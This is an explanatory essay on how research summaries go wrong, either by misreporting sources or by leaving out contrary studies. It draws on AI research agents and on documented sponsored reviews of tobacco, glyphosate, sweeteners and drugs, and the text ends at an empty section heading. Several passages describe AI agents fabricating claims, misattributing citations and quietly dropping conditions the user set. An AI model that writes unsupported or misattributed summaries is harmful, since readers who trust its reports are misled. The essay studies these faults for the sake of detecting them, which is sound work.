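# Faithfulness and selectivity in AI-generated research summaries

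## What makes a research summary faithful or selective

A research summary lets readers learn what a body of studies found without reading the studies. Examples include literature reviews in journals, briefings for officials, the opening pages of most scientific papers, and the reports with citations that AI systems now write on request. Because nobody has time to read everything, a fault in a summary reaches many people who will never read the studies it covers.

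A summary can misreport the studies it cites, or it can report them correctly but leave out the ones that disagree. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which each statement is supported by its source and preserves the source's limits and uncertainty. *Selectivity* means choosing or weighting studies so that the summary's conclusion differs from what the whole relevant literature supports. A review that cites two hundred papers out of ten thousand is selective only if the choice of papers changes the conclusion.

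### Ten trials of a sleeping pill

Suppose researchers have run ten trials of a new sleeping pill against a placebo. In four, patients on the pill slept longer. The other six were null, meaning chance could easily explain any difference between the groups.

Suppose that four of ten trials of a pill had favourable results and six had null results. A summary that cites only the four favourable trials and concludes that the pill works is selective, but it is faithful if it reports every dose, sample and effect correctly and keeps the caveats. Another summary reports the results of all ten trials and correctly concludes that the evidence is mixed, but it doubles the length of one trial, gives the wrong dose for another, and extends to adults in general a result that a third trial found in women over 65. This summary is unfaithful but not selective. A summary can also have both faults, and one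 that passes a test for either fault may still have the other.

Leaving out the six null trials makes the evidence for the pill look much stronger than it is, as a toy calculation from *The psychology of experimental psychologists* (Bishop, 2019) shows. Suppose each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A favourable result is then 16 times likelier if the pill works than if it doesn't (0.80/0.05), and a null result is 4.75 times likelier if it doesn't (0.95/0.20). Starting from even odds, the four favourable trials alone give odds of 16⁴, or about 65,000 to 1, that the pill works. Including the six null trials divides those odds by 4.75⁶, or roughly 11,500, which leaves less than 6 to 1. Readers of the four-trial summary would therefore be nearly certain that the pill works, when the full record supports that conclusion only modestly. With fewer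 favourable results, leaving out null trials can even reverse the conclusion. In Bishop's own example, three favourable and three null studies support the effect, but adding four unreported null studies turns the odds against it.

Misreporting can do as much damage, even when the reference list is perfect. If the ten-trial summary had reported three null trials as favourable, its readers would count seven favourable trials and three null ones, and the same calculation would give them odds of about 2.5 million to 1.

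The calculation treats all ten trials as equally informative, but real trials never are. A null result from a trial too small to detect an effect is weak evidence. Judging what the whole literature supports therefore requires weighing the trials' size and quality as well as counting them, and people can disagree about that judgement in good faith.

A faithfulness score does not measure what a summary leaves out. *Averaging Bias* (2026) scores faithfulness with a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, summarise and answer questions. A model that scores another system's output is called an *LLM judge*. This one receives a source document and one sentence from a summary, and passes the sentence only if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. Under the rating guidelines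 in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence stays faithful even if it omits some or all of the source's details. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021), which studies hospital discharge notes, points out that a sentence copied word for word is faithful by definition, so relevance needs a separate measure.

The gap between a faithful summary and a representative one widens when there are several sources. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), raters pass a sentence if at least one of the source articles supports it. By that rule, "trials show that the pill improves sleep" would pass even if four trials supported it and the summary left out six that did not.

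### The steps of a review, and the fault that can enter at each

A *narrative review* is a literature review whose author chooses the studies without a stated, repeatable procedure. In a *systematic review*, the authors state in advance, in a document called the protocol, how they will search for, include and appraise studies, and they report each step. Many systematic reviews contain a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the effect estimates of several studies into one, usually giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

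Whatever the type, somebody has to choose a question, search, select, read, weigh, write and cite. The choice of question can decide the answer. Reviewers' prior knowledge of the evidence may shape the question, the criteria for including studies and the outcomes they compare, as Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins warn in *Starting a review* (2024), a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews in medicine. Suppose the six null trials of the sleeping pill all lasted less than a month. A reviewer who knows this can exclude all six, without having to hide them, by asking whether the pill helps "in long-term use".

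A search limited to English or to published papers misses studies, and it misses null results disproportionately if they tend to appear elsewhere or not at all. The reviewer then decides which of the retrieved studies qualify, and can bend the criteria after seeing the results. Whiting, Savović and colleagues (2016), in *ROBIS*, a tool for judging the risk of bias in systematic reviews, recommend that at least two people screen the titles and abstracts independently. They also want a second person involved in reading the reports, because people copy figures wrongly and miss information.

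The next step is to weigh the trials, and it is easy to judge the six with disappointing results more harshly than the four with welcome ones. A review that cites all ten trials and describes each one accurately is still selective if it dismisses the null ones in a subordinate clause about "some inconsistent early findings".

Two failures of faithfulness can occur in the writing step. *Spin* is wording that makes a study's results look more favourable than the data warrant. *Overgeneralisation* means stating a finding for a wider population or set of conditions than the study covered, such as reporting a finding about women over 65 as one about adults. Under the guidelines that allow omitted details, a summary may also replace specific terms with broader ones if it preserves the original information, so a generous rater might accept "adults".

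Citing, the last step, can be selective or unfaithful. *Citation bias* is citing studies more or less often depending on the direction of their results. A *quotation error* is a reference to a real work that does not support the claim attached to it, whether or not any words are quoted. A *fabricated reference* points to a work that does not exist.

A language model on its own writes from what it learned in training. Retrieval means fetching documents from outside the model and adding their text to its input before it writes. A *research agent* is an AI system that does this over many steps, searching, reading and finally writing a cited report; vendors often call it "deep research". In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce the agent's work to three actions: sending a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked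 list of titles, addresses and short snippets; fetching the full text of a page; and ending the search to write the report.

The same seven steps apply when an agent writes the summary, but the faults take different forms. At the question step, the agent splits the user's request into smaller tasks, and the resulting plan can be workable yet silently omit a condition the user specified. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this restriction neglect in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) lists misunderstood requirements and rigid planning as types of failure. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the agent commits to one search direction while several are still plausible and can't recover later.

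According to Yu and colleagues, a search can go wrong when the agent writes vague or repeated queries, meets dead links or sites that block automated readers, or stops too soon. The search engine's ranking determines much of what is selected, and the agent may rely on whichever sources it finds first. It may read only the snippets in the results list without opening the pages. When weighing sources, it may overlook a contradiction between them or fail to use relevant evidence it has already fetched. While writing, it may fill a gap with material from its training that no fetched page supports.

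At the citing step Zhan and colleagues separate two cases that a reader would probably lump together. In misattribution, the cited document does not support the claim, though another document that the agent retrieved may. In fabrication, nothing the agent retrieved supports it. (A fabricated claim in this sense can carry a perfectly real reference, so it is not the same thing as a fabricated reference.)

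Several of these faults make a summary selective even when the agent has no preference between results. If the six null trials are on a site that blocks automated readers, the agent will summarize only the other four, and it would have summarized only the null trials if the site had hosted those four instead. A wrong claim from one round of searching can also shape the next round's queries. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for scientific work, notes that a missed study or a misattributed result passes unnoticed into whatever comes after the review.

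### Two directions of checking

One way to check a summary is to take a statement, open the reference cited for it, and decide whether the reference supports the statement. This finds misreporting and requires only the summary and the works it cites. People give this job to LLM judges because it divides easily into small pieces.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) sorts summary sentences by whether the document supports them explicitly, supports them only by implication, contradicts them, or neither supports nor contradicts them even with outside knowledge added. Checkers are likely to disagree about whether a sentence is a fair inference or an invention. When the document an agent cites doesn't support a claim, Zhan and colleagues then search everything else the agent retrieved to learn whether the reference is wrong or the claim is unsupported altogether.

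In the sleeping pill example, someone using this procedure finds all three errors in the ten-trial summary but nothing wrong with the four-trial summary, however careful the checker is.

A checker can also work in the other direction, from the literature to the summary, by listing the studies that a complete summary would have considered and looking for any that are missing. *Recall* is the share of the relevant studies that a search or a review includes. It is 40% for the four-trial summary and 100% for the other. A summary can have low recall without being selective. For example, one that cited two of the favourable trials and three of the null ones would have a recall of only 50% but would still show the literature in its true proportions. The checker therefore has to look at the direction of the missing studies' results, and then at whether the conclusion fits the whole set, since a summary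 may cite every study and still weigh the evidence badly.

All this takes knowledge that the summary does not contain. Bishop observes that even a scholar who reads every cited work is unlikely to find the relevant studies that the review left out. In one of her own cases, a 2013 paper stated that brain scans show part of the cerebellum, the vermis, to be smaller in autistic children. She checked the claim against its source and found that the vermis was small only relative to the rest of the cerebellum, which was larger than usual. She was already suspicious because she remembered few consistent findings from a conference years earlier, and a quick search turned up a meta-analysis of 16 scanning studies. Five reported a larger cerebellum in autism and one reported a smaller one. A reader who did not remember that conference would have had little reason to search.

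Someone compiles the list of relevant studies, and that list may also be missing unpublished trials. So whether a summary counts as leaving studies out always depends on the list it is compared with.

Systematic reviews ease the problem by reporting some of the outside knowledge. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), a checklist for reporting such reviews, asks authors to give their full search strategies and the date of each search, and to cite studies that seemed to qualify but were excluded, with reasons. A sceptical reader can then repeat the search. A protocol that predates the review shows whether the criteria were set before the results, which Whiting and colleagues say is difficult to know without one. Following the checklist shows that authors reported their steps, but not that the steps were good.

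### Why the text rarely shows intent

Even if a check of the literature shows that the four-trial summary is selective, readers can't tell from its wording alone whether the writer meant to mislead. The same words could have come from a consultant to the manufacturer, a tired academic who searched one database, or an agent that stopped after its fourth useful page.

Bishop uses herself as an example. In talks on children's language problems, she used to cite three twin studies that all pointed to a strong genetic component. In 2005, another study reported very different findings. She failed to mention it for a year or two, although she had collaborated with its authors and knew the results well. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review. An outsider who knew of the collaboration could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that she left the study out deliberately.

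Deliberate selective presentation is called *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. Bishop's impression is that selective presentation is common in literature reviews, but she considers it "impossible to establish" how much is deliberate and how much is due to memory.

A review is *commissioned* when a party with an interest in its conclusion requests or pays for it. The commission suggests a motive for selectivity but does not by itself show that the review is wrong. Better evidence of intent usually lies outside the text, in letters, contracts and earlier drafts. For an AI system, the nearest equivalents are its instructions and the log of what it fetched. A log can show that an agent opened all six null trials and used none of them, and most human authors leave less evidence than that. But commercial systems expose only part of the log, so Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct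 the steps from what the products display to users.

Researchers have studied these faults with several designs, and no single design can detect all of them.

| Kind of evidence | Fault it can detect |
|---|---|
| Internal documents about reviews written for a sponsor | Selectivity, and sometimes the intent behind it |
| Comparisons of reviews by sponsor and by quality checklist | Conclusions that lean with the sponsor; weak search, selection or appraisal |
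| Tracing of which studies later papers cite | Citation bias and omission |
| Audits of references | Quotation errors and fabricated references |
| Controlled experiments on AI summaries of single studies | Overgeneralisation, spin and lost caveats |
| Audits of AI research agents in use | Unsupported claims and faulty citations |
| Comparisons of AI reviews with a known body of literature | Omission, measured as recall, and conclusions that do not fit the whole |
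| Experiments that push AI toward a chosen conclusion | Slant that an instruction or a user's stated view causes |
| Experiments on readers | Which of the two faults people notice unaided |
| Tests of automated checkers | Which of the two faults software catches, and how often it errs |

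## What internal documents reveal about reviews written for a sponsor

Lawsuits in the United States sometimes reveal the drafts, comments and emails behind a sponsored review. During *discovery*, when each side must give the other relevant records, companies have handed over millions of pages, many of which later became public. Krimsky and Gillam (2018), in *Roundup litigation discovery documents*, mention earlier disclosures of this kind about lead, vinyl chloride, asbestos, drugs and tobacco.

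Two reviews are unusually well documented. Philip Morris paid for one, on sudden infant death, and its executives encouraged the author to weaken his conclusion. The other, on the weedkiller glyphosate, carries the names of three outside scientists, but employees of the manufacturer, Monsanto, appear to have written much of it.

### The review of sudden infant death

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the unexplained death of a seemingly healthy baby. In 1997 California's environmental agency listed the mother's smoking during pregnancy and secondhand smoke after the birth as separate risk factors for SIDS. According to *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (Tong, England and Glantz, 2005), Philip Morris executives feared that harm to babies would be a powerful argument for smoke-free homes and workplaces.

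The company's Swiss subsidiary had already sought "independent" consultants. Two of them, Peter Lee and Allison Thornton, wrote a review suggesting that parents' smoking might not be to blame, because earlier studies might not have fully accounted for other differences between smoking and non-smoking families. The review was cited only once, in the next review that the industry funded.

In 1997, Philip Morris commissioned Frank Sullivan to review every possible risk factor for SIDS, and he wrote the review with Susan Barlow. The company budgeted $50,000 to $100,000 and planned to supply the literature review itself and have Sullivan write the paper, according to the University of California, San Francisco's *Tobacco industry pays scientists to challenge secondhand smoke's link to infant death* (2005). A sponsor that supplies the literature does the search and much of the selection, so even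 a scrupulous writer would start from the sponsor's choice of studies.

The files became public through a 1998 settlement between the tobacco industry and a number of states, as HealthDay reported in *Tobacco Giant Downplayed Smoking Link to SIDS*. Tong and colleagues searched an archive of 40 million pages and found 30 relevant documents. These included two drafts of Sullivan's review and the executives' formal comments on the first draft, so the researchers could compare both drafts with the published article.

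In the first draft, Sullivan concluded that smoking in pregnancy and smoke after birth were independent risk factors, meaning that each raises the risk even after allowing for the other. He then received the comments and met the company's scientific executives. The final version, published in April 2001, emphasised smoking in pregnancy and called the effects of smoke after birth "less well established". That fitted the public position of the company, which accepted that smoking harms smokers but attributed the claim about secondhand smoke to public health officials.

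Sullivan made three additions that supported the new conclusion. He described Lee's review, so Philip Morris had now paid for both the review and a paper citing it. He added a 1999 study that measured cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, in urine and found no link with SIDS, though it had too few cases to be likely to find one. He also criticised the US National Cancer Institute's report that secondhand smoke causes SIDS. The slant came from how he weighed the evidence, which did not require him to misreport any study.

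The published article disclosed the company's funding but did not mention that executives had commented on the draft and met the author before the conclusion changed. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* describes a similar omission in a 772-page book on nicotine analysis, which stated that Philip Morris had paid part of the cost but not that the company's scientists, lawyers and managers had revised the chapters.

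Without the files, a careful reader in 2001 could have learned about the funding, which was disclosed in print. The review's disagreement with the National Cancer Institute was a reason to look up the institute's report, and anyone who opened the cotinine study could have seen how small it was. Only the files showed that Sullivan had first written the opposite and that the change followed the company's comments.

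The draft doesn't prove that the published conclusion was wrong, though. Authors routinely change drafts after comments, often for the better. "Less well established" might even be literally true if the evidence on pregnancy is stronger. The case against the revision has to come from the studies themselves. Tong and colleagues give odds ratios for secondhand smoke and SIDS of 1.4 to 5.1, where 1 would mean no link. That range overlaps considerably with the 1.7 to 12.9 for putting a baby to sleep on its front, which was already the target of a national campaign. Parents who concluded from the review that smoke after birth was a doubtful danger would have been badly served. By 2004, other papers had cited the review at least 19 times.

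### The glyphosate review and the emails about it

Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, developed Roundup, whose active ingredient is glyphosate. In April 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of them Monsanto employees, published a review of glyphosate's safety in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. They concluded that "under present and expected conditions of use" Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026) quotes the review's acknowledgments, in which the authors thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and named key personnel who gave "scientific support".

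*Ghostwriting* means writing a substantial part of a text that appears under other people's names. It often occurs alongside a related fault, where people who wrote little sign as authors. William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist, described both in an email in February 2015. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, was about to assess glyphosate, and Monsanto expected an unwelcome verdict and wanted papers to counter it. Krimsky and Gillam report that Heydens suggested staff "ghost-write" some sections of a new paper. This would save money, and outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added: "Recall that is how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000."

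The 2000 paper and emails from the time support Heydens's sentence, which would be thin evidence by itself because he wrote it fifteen years later. The paper names him among the Monsanto staff its authors had consulted, so he had some direct knowledge of the work. In May 2000 a Monsanto official, Lisa Drake, credited seven employees with three years of work that included "writing" and "relationship building with the papers' authors", according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*. She expected the paper to become "the" reference on Roundup's safety. An executive asked whether eight people could have Roundup polo shirts as thanks.

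Together, the emails make it likely that company staff wrote a good part of the review. They don't show which passages the staff wrote, or how much Williams, Kroes and Munro changed. Williams's employer, New York Medical College, said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that he broke its rule against putting his name to ghostwritten work.

### Eight years from disclosure to retraction

The emails became public in 2017. In 2018, three other glyphosate papers co-written by Williams received long corrections because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or its involvement. Krimsky and Gillam printed the Heydens email in an academic journal that year, and *Suborning science for profit* (2021) analysed Monsanto's conduct in another journal. The 2000 review stayed in the literature without a warning.

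Martin van den Berg, an editor-in-chief who took over long after 2000, told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained to him directly before 2025 (*Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). He described the court files and the journal's business as "two parallel information streams". The delay apparently arose because everybody who knew about the ghostwriting either assumed somebody else would complain or did not think to.

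Alexander Kaurov, of Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, published a study in 2025 that traced citations of the review in research papers, official documents and Wikipedia. The review was among the most cited 0.1% of the academic literature on glyphosate, and the vast majority of papers citing it did not mention its doubtful origins. In *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), an essay for Undark, Kaurov and Oreskes recount that Wikipedia editors defended keeping it because it had passed peer review and no journal had retracted it. Health New Zealand cited the review in guidelines published in 2024, seven years after the emails came out.

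The effect of all these citations is harder to judge. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) referred to the review in its 2016 assessment, but a spokesman told The New Lede that the agency had never relied on it for its conclusions. An agency can cite a review without relying on it, so a citation count doesn't show how much the review influenced decisions.

Kaurov and Oreskes asked for a retraction on 25 July 2025. The editors investigated for a month, and the retraction notice appeared online in November. Most of van den Berg's concerns were that Monsanto employees had apparently co-written the review without being credited as authors. He also objected that its conclusion about cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies existed. *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, an account by the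 advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, reports that he also said some authors may have received undisclosed payments from the company, and wrote that the editors had "lost confidence in the results and conclusions". Williams, the only surviving author, did not reply to him.

### The defence of the review

Bayer maintains that the acknowledgments described Monsanto's role appropriately. They did name the people involved, which Sullivan's disclosure did not do for Philip Morris. But a reader told that company staff gave "scientific support" would probably picture them supplying data and answering questions.

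Christopher Borgert, a Florida consultant whose clients have included Monsanto and Bayer, organised the fullest defence. He told Undark that he would expect Monsanto staff to have drafted summaries of the studies, and that standards of authorship were looser in 2000. If the Heydens email is literally accurate, he said, the staff "probably should have been authors", but he would still not call it ghostwriting because the paper acknowledged them. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as ghostwriting.

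On 14 July 2026 he and 65 co-signatories published an editorial in *EXCLI Journal* demanding that the retraction be reversed. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) answer the charge about missing studies by saying that the studies belonged to other companies, so Monsanto had no right to share them; that the 2000 paper disclosed their exclusion; and that later reviewers with access to everything reached similar conclusions.

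The point about ownership is a good answer to the suspicion that the authors hid unwelcome results, but only for unpublished studies. Accounts of the notice differ on whether the studies were published. The New Lede describes the neglected research as published, while Borgert and colleagues name studies from two organisations, including Inveresk Research International, and call them proprietary. Even if Borgert and colleagues are right, the conclusion about cancer rested on data from the company that sold the product, and being unable to see the rest is a reason for a more cautious conclusion than "does not pose a health risk". If the paper did disclose the exclusion, readers in 2000 could see that the evidence was partial.

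The argument from later assessments matters most because it bears on whether the missing studies would have changed the conclusion. Borgert and colleagues cite the EPA, the European food safety and chemicals agencies, a joint panel of two United Nations bodies, and Japan's food safety commission. They also rely on two journal articles that have their own problems.

David Saltmiras of Monsanto wrote in an internal memo that he "ghost wrote" Helmut Greim and colleagues' 2015 review of fourteen rodent studies. Saltmiras was a named author, and Bayer points out that the article identified him as a Monsanto employee. His involvement was therefore not hidden, as it usually is in ghostwriting, but the memo still gives reason to ask what his co-authors contributed. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, is investigating this article and a 2013 one by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, as Retraction Watch reported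 in *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Kirkland denies any ghostwriting, and one of Greim's co-authors stands by their article.

The other is a 2016 report, with Williams as first author, by expert panels that a Monsanto contractor assembled. The authors declared that no Monsanto employee had reviewed their manuscripts before submission. According to Krimsky and Gillam, emails show Heydens editing drafts and telling the contractor "what I think should stay, what can go". Gillam worked for U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on these issues, but the quotation comes from public court files.

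Without the two articles, the editorial loses some support but can still rely on the regulators' assessments. IARC took the opposing view. Its own page confirms that in March 2015 it classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A). Retraction Watch's story on the retraction wrongly gave the classification as "possibly carcinogenic", the label for a weaker category, though its 2026 story has it right. The toxicologist Ian Shaw made the same mistake in comments to the Science Media Centre for *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*.

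IARC and the regulators disagree about glyphosate partly because they read different studies and answer different questions. IARC (2015) uses only public evidence, and says that many regulators rely mainly on industry studies that outsiders cannot see. It found "sufficient" evidence of cancer in animals and "limited" evidence in people. It also classifies *hazard*, whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators judge *risk*, how likely harm is at the doses people are exposed to. The two positions can be compatible, as Shaw's own review shows. He considers glyphosate a likely human carcinogen, but thinks the dose from food residues is negligible and farm workers' exposure is a significantly greater risk.

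### The signatories' interests

In the editorial, 56 of the 66 signatories declare no interests. The other ten are identified only by initials. Two report employment by organisations with a possible interest in glyphosate products, five report consulting or other paid work related to such products, and six, including Borgert, report taking part in regulatory or legal proceedings for interested parties. Some are in more than one group. The initials "AF" appear in all three groups and fit two signatories, so readers can't tell which signatory declared the most interests.

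The declaration covers only the past five years, so it leaves out both Greim's 2015 article, which the editorial cites as support, and the 2016 report, which Greim, Colin Berry and Keith Solomon helped write. All three signed the editorial. Berry declares proceedings, but Greim and Solomon are not on the list. The signatories also include the current editor of *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, which published all three disputed articles, and the journal's editor at the time. The editorial prints their affiliations but leaves readers to make the connection.

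Borgert and colleagues issued a correction to their editorial on 27 July 2026, but added nothing about their interests. They removed a reference to an article by "Mozart M", calling the citation information incorrect and the article superfluous. The article is the Retraction Watch story on the retraction, and Mike Mozart is the name in its photo credit, but they did not fix the name and keep the reference. They had stated in the editorial that AI helped them search for articles and assemble a first draft from their summaries, but they did not explain in the correction how the error arose.

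They in turn object that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they describe as linked to campaigns against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study. Kaurov has declared that funding. An interest on either side is a reason to check the work. This study is easy to check because the contents of the emails don't depend on who funded it.

### Hidden authorship and a false conclusion

Van den Berg did not rule on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Oliver Jones, a chemist at RMIT University in Melbourne, told the Science Media Centre that unclear authorship doesn't automatically make results wrong, and Shaw said that only an unbiased look at the data could settle whether the authors were right. Both are correct. If all ten trials of the sleeping pill had been favourable, a favourable review secretly written by the manufacturer would still have reached a sound conclusion, even though its authorship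 was dishonest.

Hidden authorship still matters because it changes how much weight the reviewers' judgement deserves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that independent reviewers would call a product safe 90% of the time if it is safe and 30% of the time if it isn't. A verdict of "safe" from them then triples the odds that the product is safe (0.90/0.30). A manufacturer's staff might call it safe 99% of the time if it is and 90% of the time if it isn't, so the same verdict from them multiplies the odds by only 1.1. A reader who started at even odds and believed the review was independent would move to 3 to 1, and should return to roughly even on learning that the company wrote it. This discovery isn't evidence that the product is dangerous, and the reader has to weigh the studies in the review again, separately from its verdict.

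Readers could do some of that weighing without the court files. They could see that the 2000 review acknowledged Monsanto's help and that its conclusion was unusually absolute. Shaw, who thinks there is always some risk, also criticises the review for considering only damage to DNA and missing other ways a chemical might cause cancer, an objection a toxicologist could have made from the published text. Readers needed the files to learn that company staff counted the writing among their own achievements, and that one of them later recommended the arrangement as a way to save money.

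### Why court files cannot show how common this is

Both cases are public because people sued. Lawyers choose products with injured customers and companies able to pay, then look for the documents most damaging to the defendant. Researchers search the documents that become public, also for signs of interference. If a sponsor paid for a review and didn't interfere, there would be nothing for lawyers to show a jury. It is therefore unclear whether tobacco and Roundup are among the worst examples or only among the best documented.

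The files can also miss cases. Many products never lead to a lawsuit, some companies settle before the documents become public, and a request made by telephone leaves no draft. Nathan Donley of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, told AFP he was sure there are a lot of ghostwritten papers like the glyphosate review, TerraDaily reported. He may well be right, but nobody can estimate the number from court files. A handful of proven cases is compatible with one sponsored review in five being ghostwritten, or one in five thousand, because nobody knows how many sponsored reviews exist. To estimate how often conclusions lean towards a sponsor, researchers need a sample of reviews chosen without regard to lawsuits, including the many whose drafts nobody will ever see.

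## Comparing reviews by sponsor and by quality checklist

Such a sample exists wherever many people have reviewed the same question. Researchers collect every review of, say, passive smoking and record what each one concludes. Assessors score each review on how carefully it was done, without knowing who wrote it or paid for it. The researchers then look up the sponsors and test whether quality or sponsorship predicts the conclusion. If quality does, careful and careless reviewers are reaching different answers, and readers can follow the careful ones. If sponsorship still predicts the conclusion among reviews of equal quality, the slant comes from something the quality score doesn't measure.

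Comparing reviews by sponsor and by quality checklist doesn't require drafts or emails, so it can cover sponsors that nobody has sued. But it can show only that a group of reviews leans one way, not that a particular review is slanted or which conclusion is true.

### Passive smoking

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published in English between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors, who knew neither the authors' names nor the hypotheses, scored each review's quality. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew that the author had received industry money or participated in industry-sponsored activities.

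Of the 106 reviews, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Authors with industry affiliations wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those (94%) reached this conclusion, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

The odds of a no-harm conclusion were therefore 29 to 2 with an industry affiliation and 10 to 65 without one, an odds ratio of about 94. That raw figure could mislead if the affiliated reviews also differed from the rest in other ways, such as age or quality. Barnes and Bero therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts the odds while the others stay fixed. After they adjusted for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, the odds ratio was 88.4. No other factor, including quality, predicted the conclusion. The 95% confidence interval ran from 16.4 to 476.5, so the exact size of the effect is very uncertain, but even the lower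 bound is very large.

These results don't show that money changed anyone's mind, because a company can get the same pattern by finding scientists who already doubt the evidence and paying them to write reviews. The effect on readers is much the same, since either way the company's money affects which reviews exist.

### Drug comparisons

In *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues (2008) looked for every meta-analysis published in English in 2004 that compared drugs with one another. They found 39, of which 10 had industry support, 18 had non-profit support or none, and 11 included no statement about support.

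Two people scored each meta-analysis on a nine-question index with an overall mark of up to 7. The median was 6 for the independent meta-analyses and 2.5 for those with industry support. The two groups differed most in how they searched for and chose studies, which are steps where selectivity can enter. The search was reasonably comprehensive in 17 of the 18 independent meta-analyses and 4 of the 10 industry-supported ones. The authors avoided bias in choosing studies in 12 of the independent meta-analyses and 1 of the industry-supported ones. Two of the industry-supported meta-analyses included only studies that the company had provided.

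The evidence about conclusions is much weaker. Four of the 10 industry-supported meta-analyses recommended the experimental drug without reservations, compared with four of the 18 independent ones. Chance could easily produce this difference in so small a sample. In all four industry-supported cases, the sponsor sold the recommended drug but not its rival.

Much of the gap in quality may be between Cochrane reviews and all others, more than between independent and sponsored reviews. Nine of the 18 independent meta-analyses were Cochrane reviews, which scored very well, and when Jørgensen and colleagues dropped all the Cochrane reviews, the medians fell to 3 and 2. The assessors also knew who had supported each meta-analysis. One of the index's developers had worked on Cochrane's handbook, and all five researchers belonged to the Nordic Cochrane Centre.

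The 39 meta-analyses are also hard to compare because they covered different drugs, some of which deserve a recommendation. An earlier study from the same centre, published in 2006, avoided this problem by pairing industry-supported meta-analyses with Cochrane reviews of the same drugs for the same disease. According to Jørgensen and colleagues' summary, the results were similar within pairs, but the industry-supported meta-analyses were more likely to recommend the experimental drug.

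### The gap between results and conclusions

If two reviews have similar results but different conclusions, at least one of the conclusions is based on something besides the results. Lunny, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, distinguish bias in a review's results, meaning its estimates of how well a treatment works, from bias in its conclusions, meaning its interpretation of those estimates. Readers can look for bias in the conclusions using only the review itself, by tallying the results in its tables and comparing them with the last sentence of the abstract.

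Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, compared 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. (Bero also co-authored the passive smoking study.) They coded a review's results as favourable to the drinks if more than half of its studies favoured them in every population it covered, and coded its conclusions separately.

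Sweetener companies funded four of the reviews. Three of these had favourable results, and all four had favourable conclusions. Competitors in the sugar and water industries funded another four, all with unfavourable conclusions. Of the remaining 23 reviews, only one had favourable results, yet 15 had favourable conclusions.

The authors' finances partly explain this. In 22 of the 31 reviews, at least one author had a financial tie to the food industry. Eighteen of these 22 reached favourable conclusions, but only four of the 18 had favourable results. Five had unfavourable results, and nine had results too muddled to code. Only one of the nine reviews whose authors had no known ties reached a favourable conclusion. Readers could not have spotted the five clear mismatches from the funding line, because industry had sponsored none of them. In 13 of the 31 reviews, the authors had not disclosed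 their ties in the article, and Mandrioli and colleagues found them by searching databases, CVs and other papers.

Mandrioli and colleagues' coding rules probably exaggerate the gap. Mixed results counted as unfavourable, while a conclusion that the evidence was inconclusive counted as favourable. A review that found mixed results and called the evidence inconclusive would therefore have been coded as a mismatch, and some of the five may be harmless mismatches of this kind. The same rules applied to authors with and without ties, so the difference between the two groups still needs explaining. But their word "spin" may be too strong in some cases.

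Readers could have caught an error in their own abstract in the same way. It gave the share of favourable conclusions among authors without ties as 4 of 9, next to a risk ratio of 7.36. But dividing 18/22 by 4/9 gives about 1.8. The article's table showed the share as 1 of 9, which does give 7.36. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020) fixed the error three and a half years later in *Correction*.

Comparing a review's results with its conclusions does not show whether relevant studies were left out. The four-trial summary of the sleeping pill would pass easily. Something similar seems to have happened with the drug meta-analyses. One of the nine questions on the index was whether the reported data supported the conclusions. The answer was yes for nine of the ten industry-supported meta-analyses and 15 of the 18 independent ones. If those nine were slanted, the slant entered during the search or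 the choice of studies, before anyone wrote the conclusions.

### Eight reviews of one weight-loss drug

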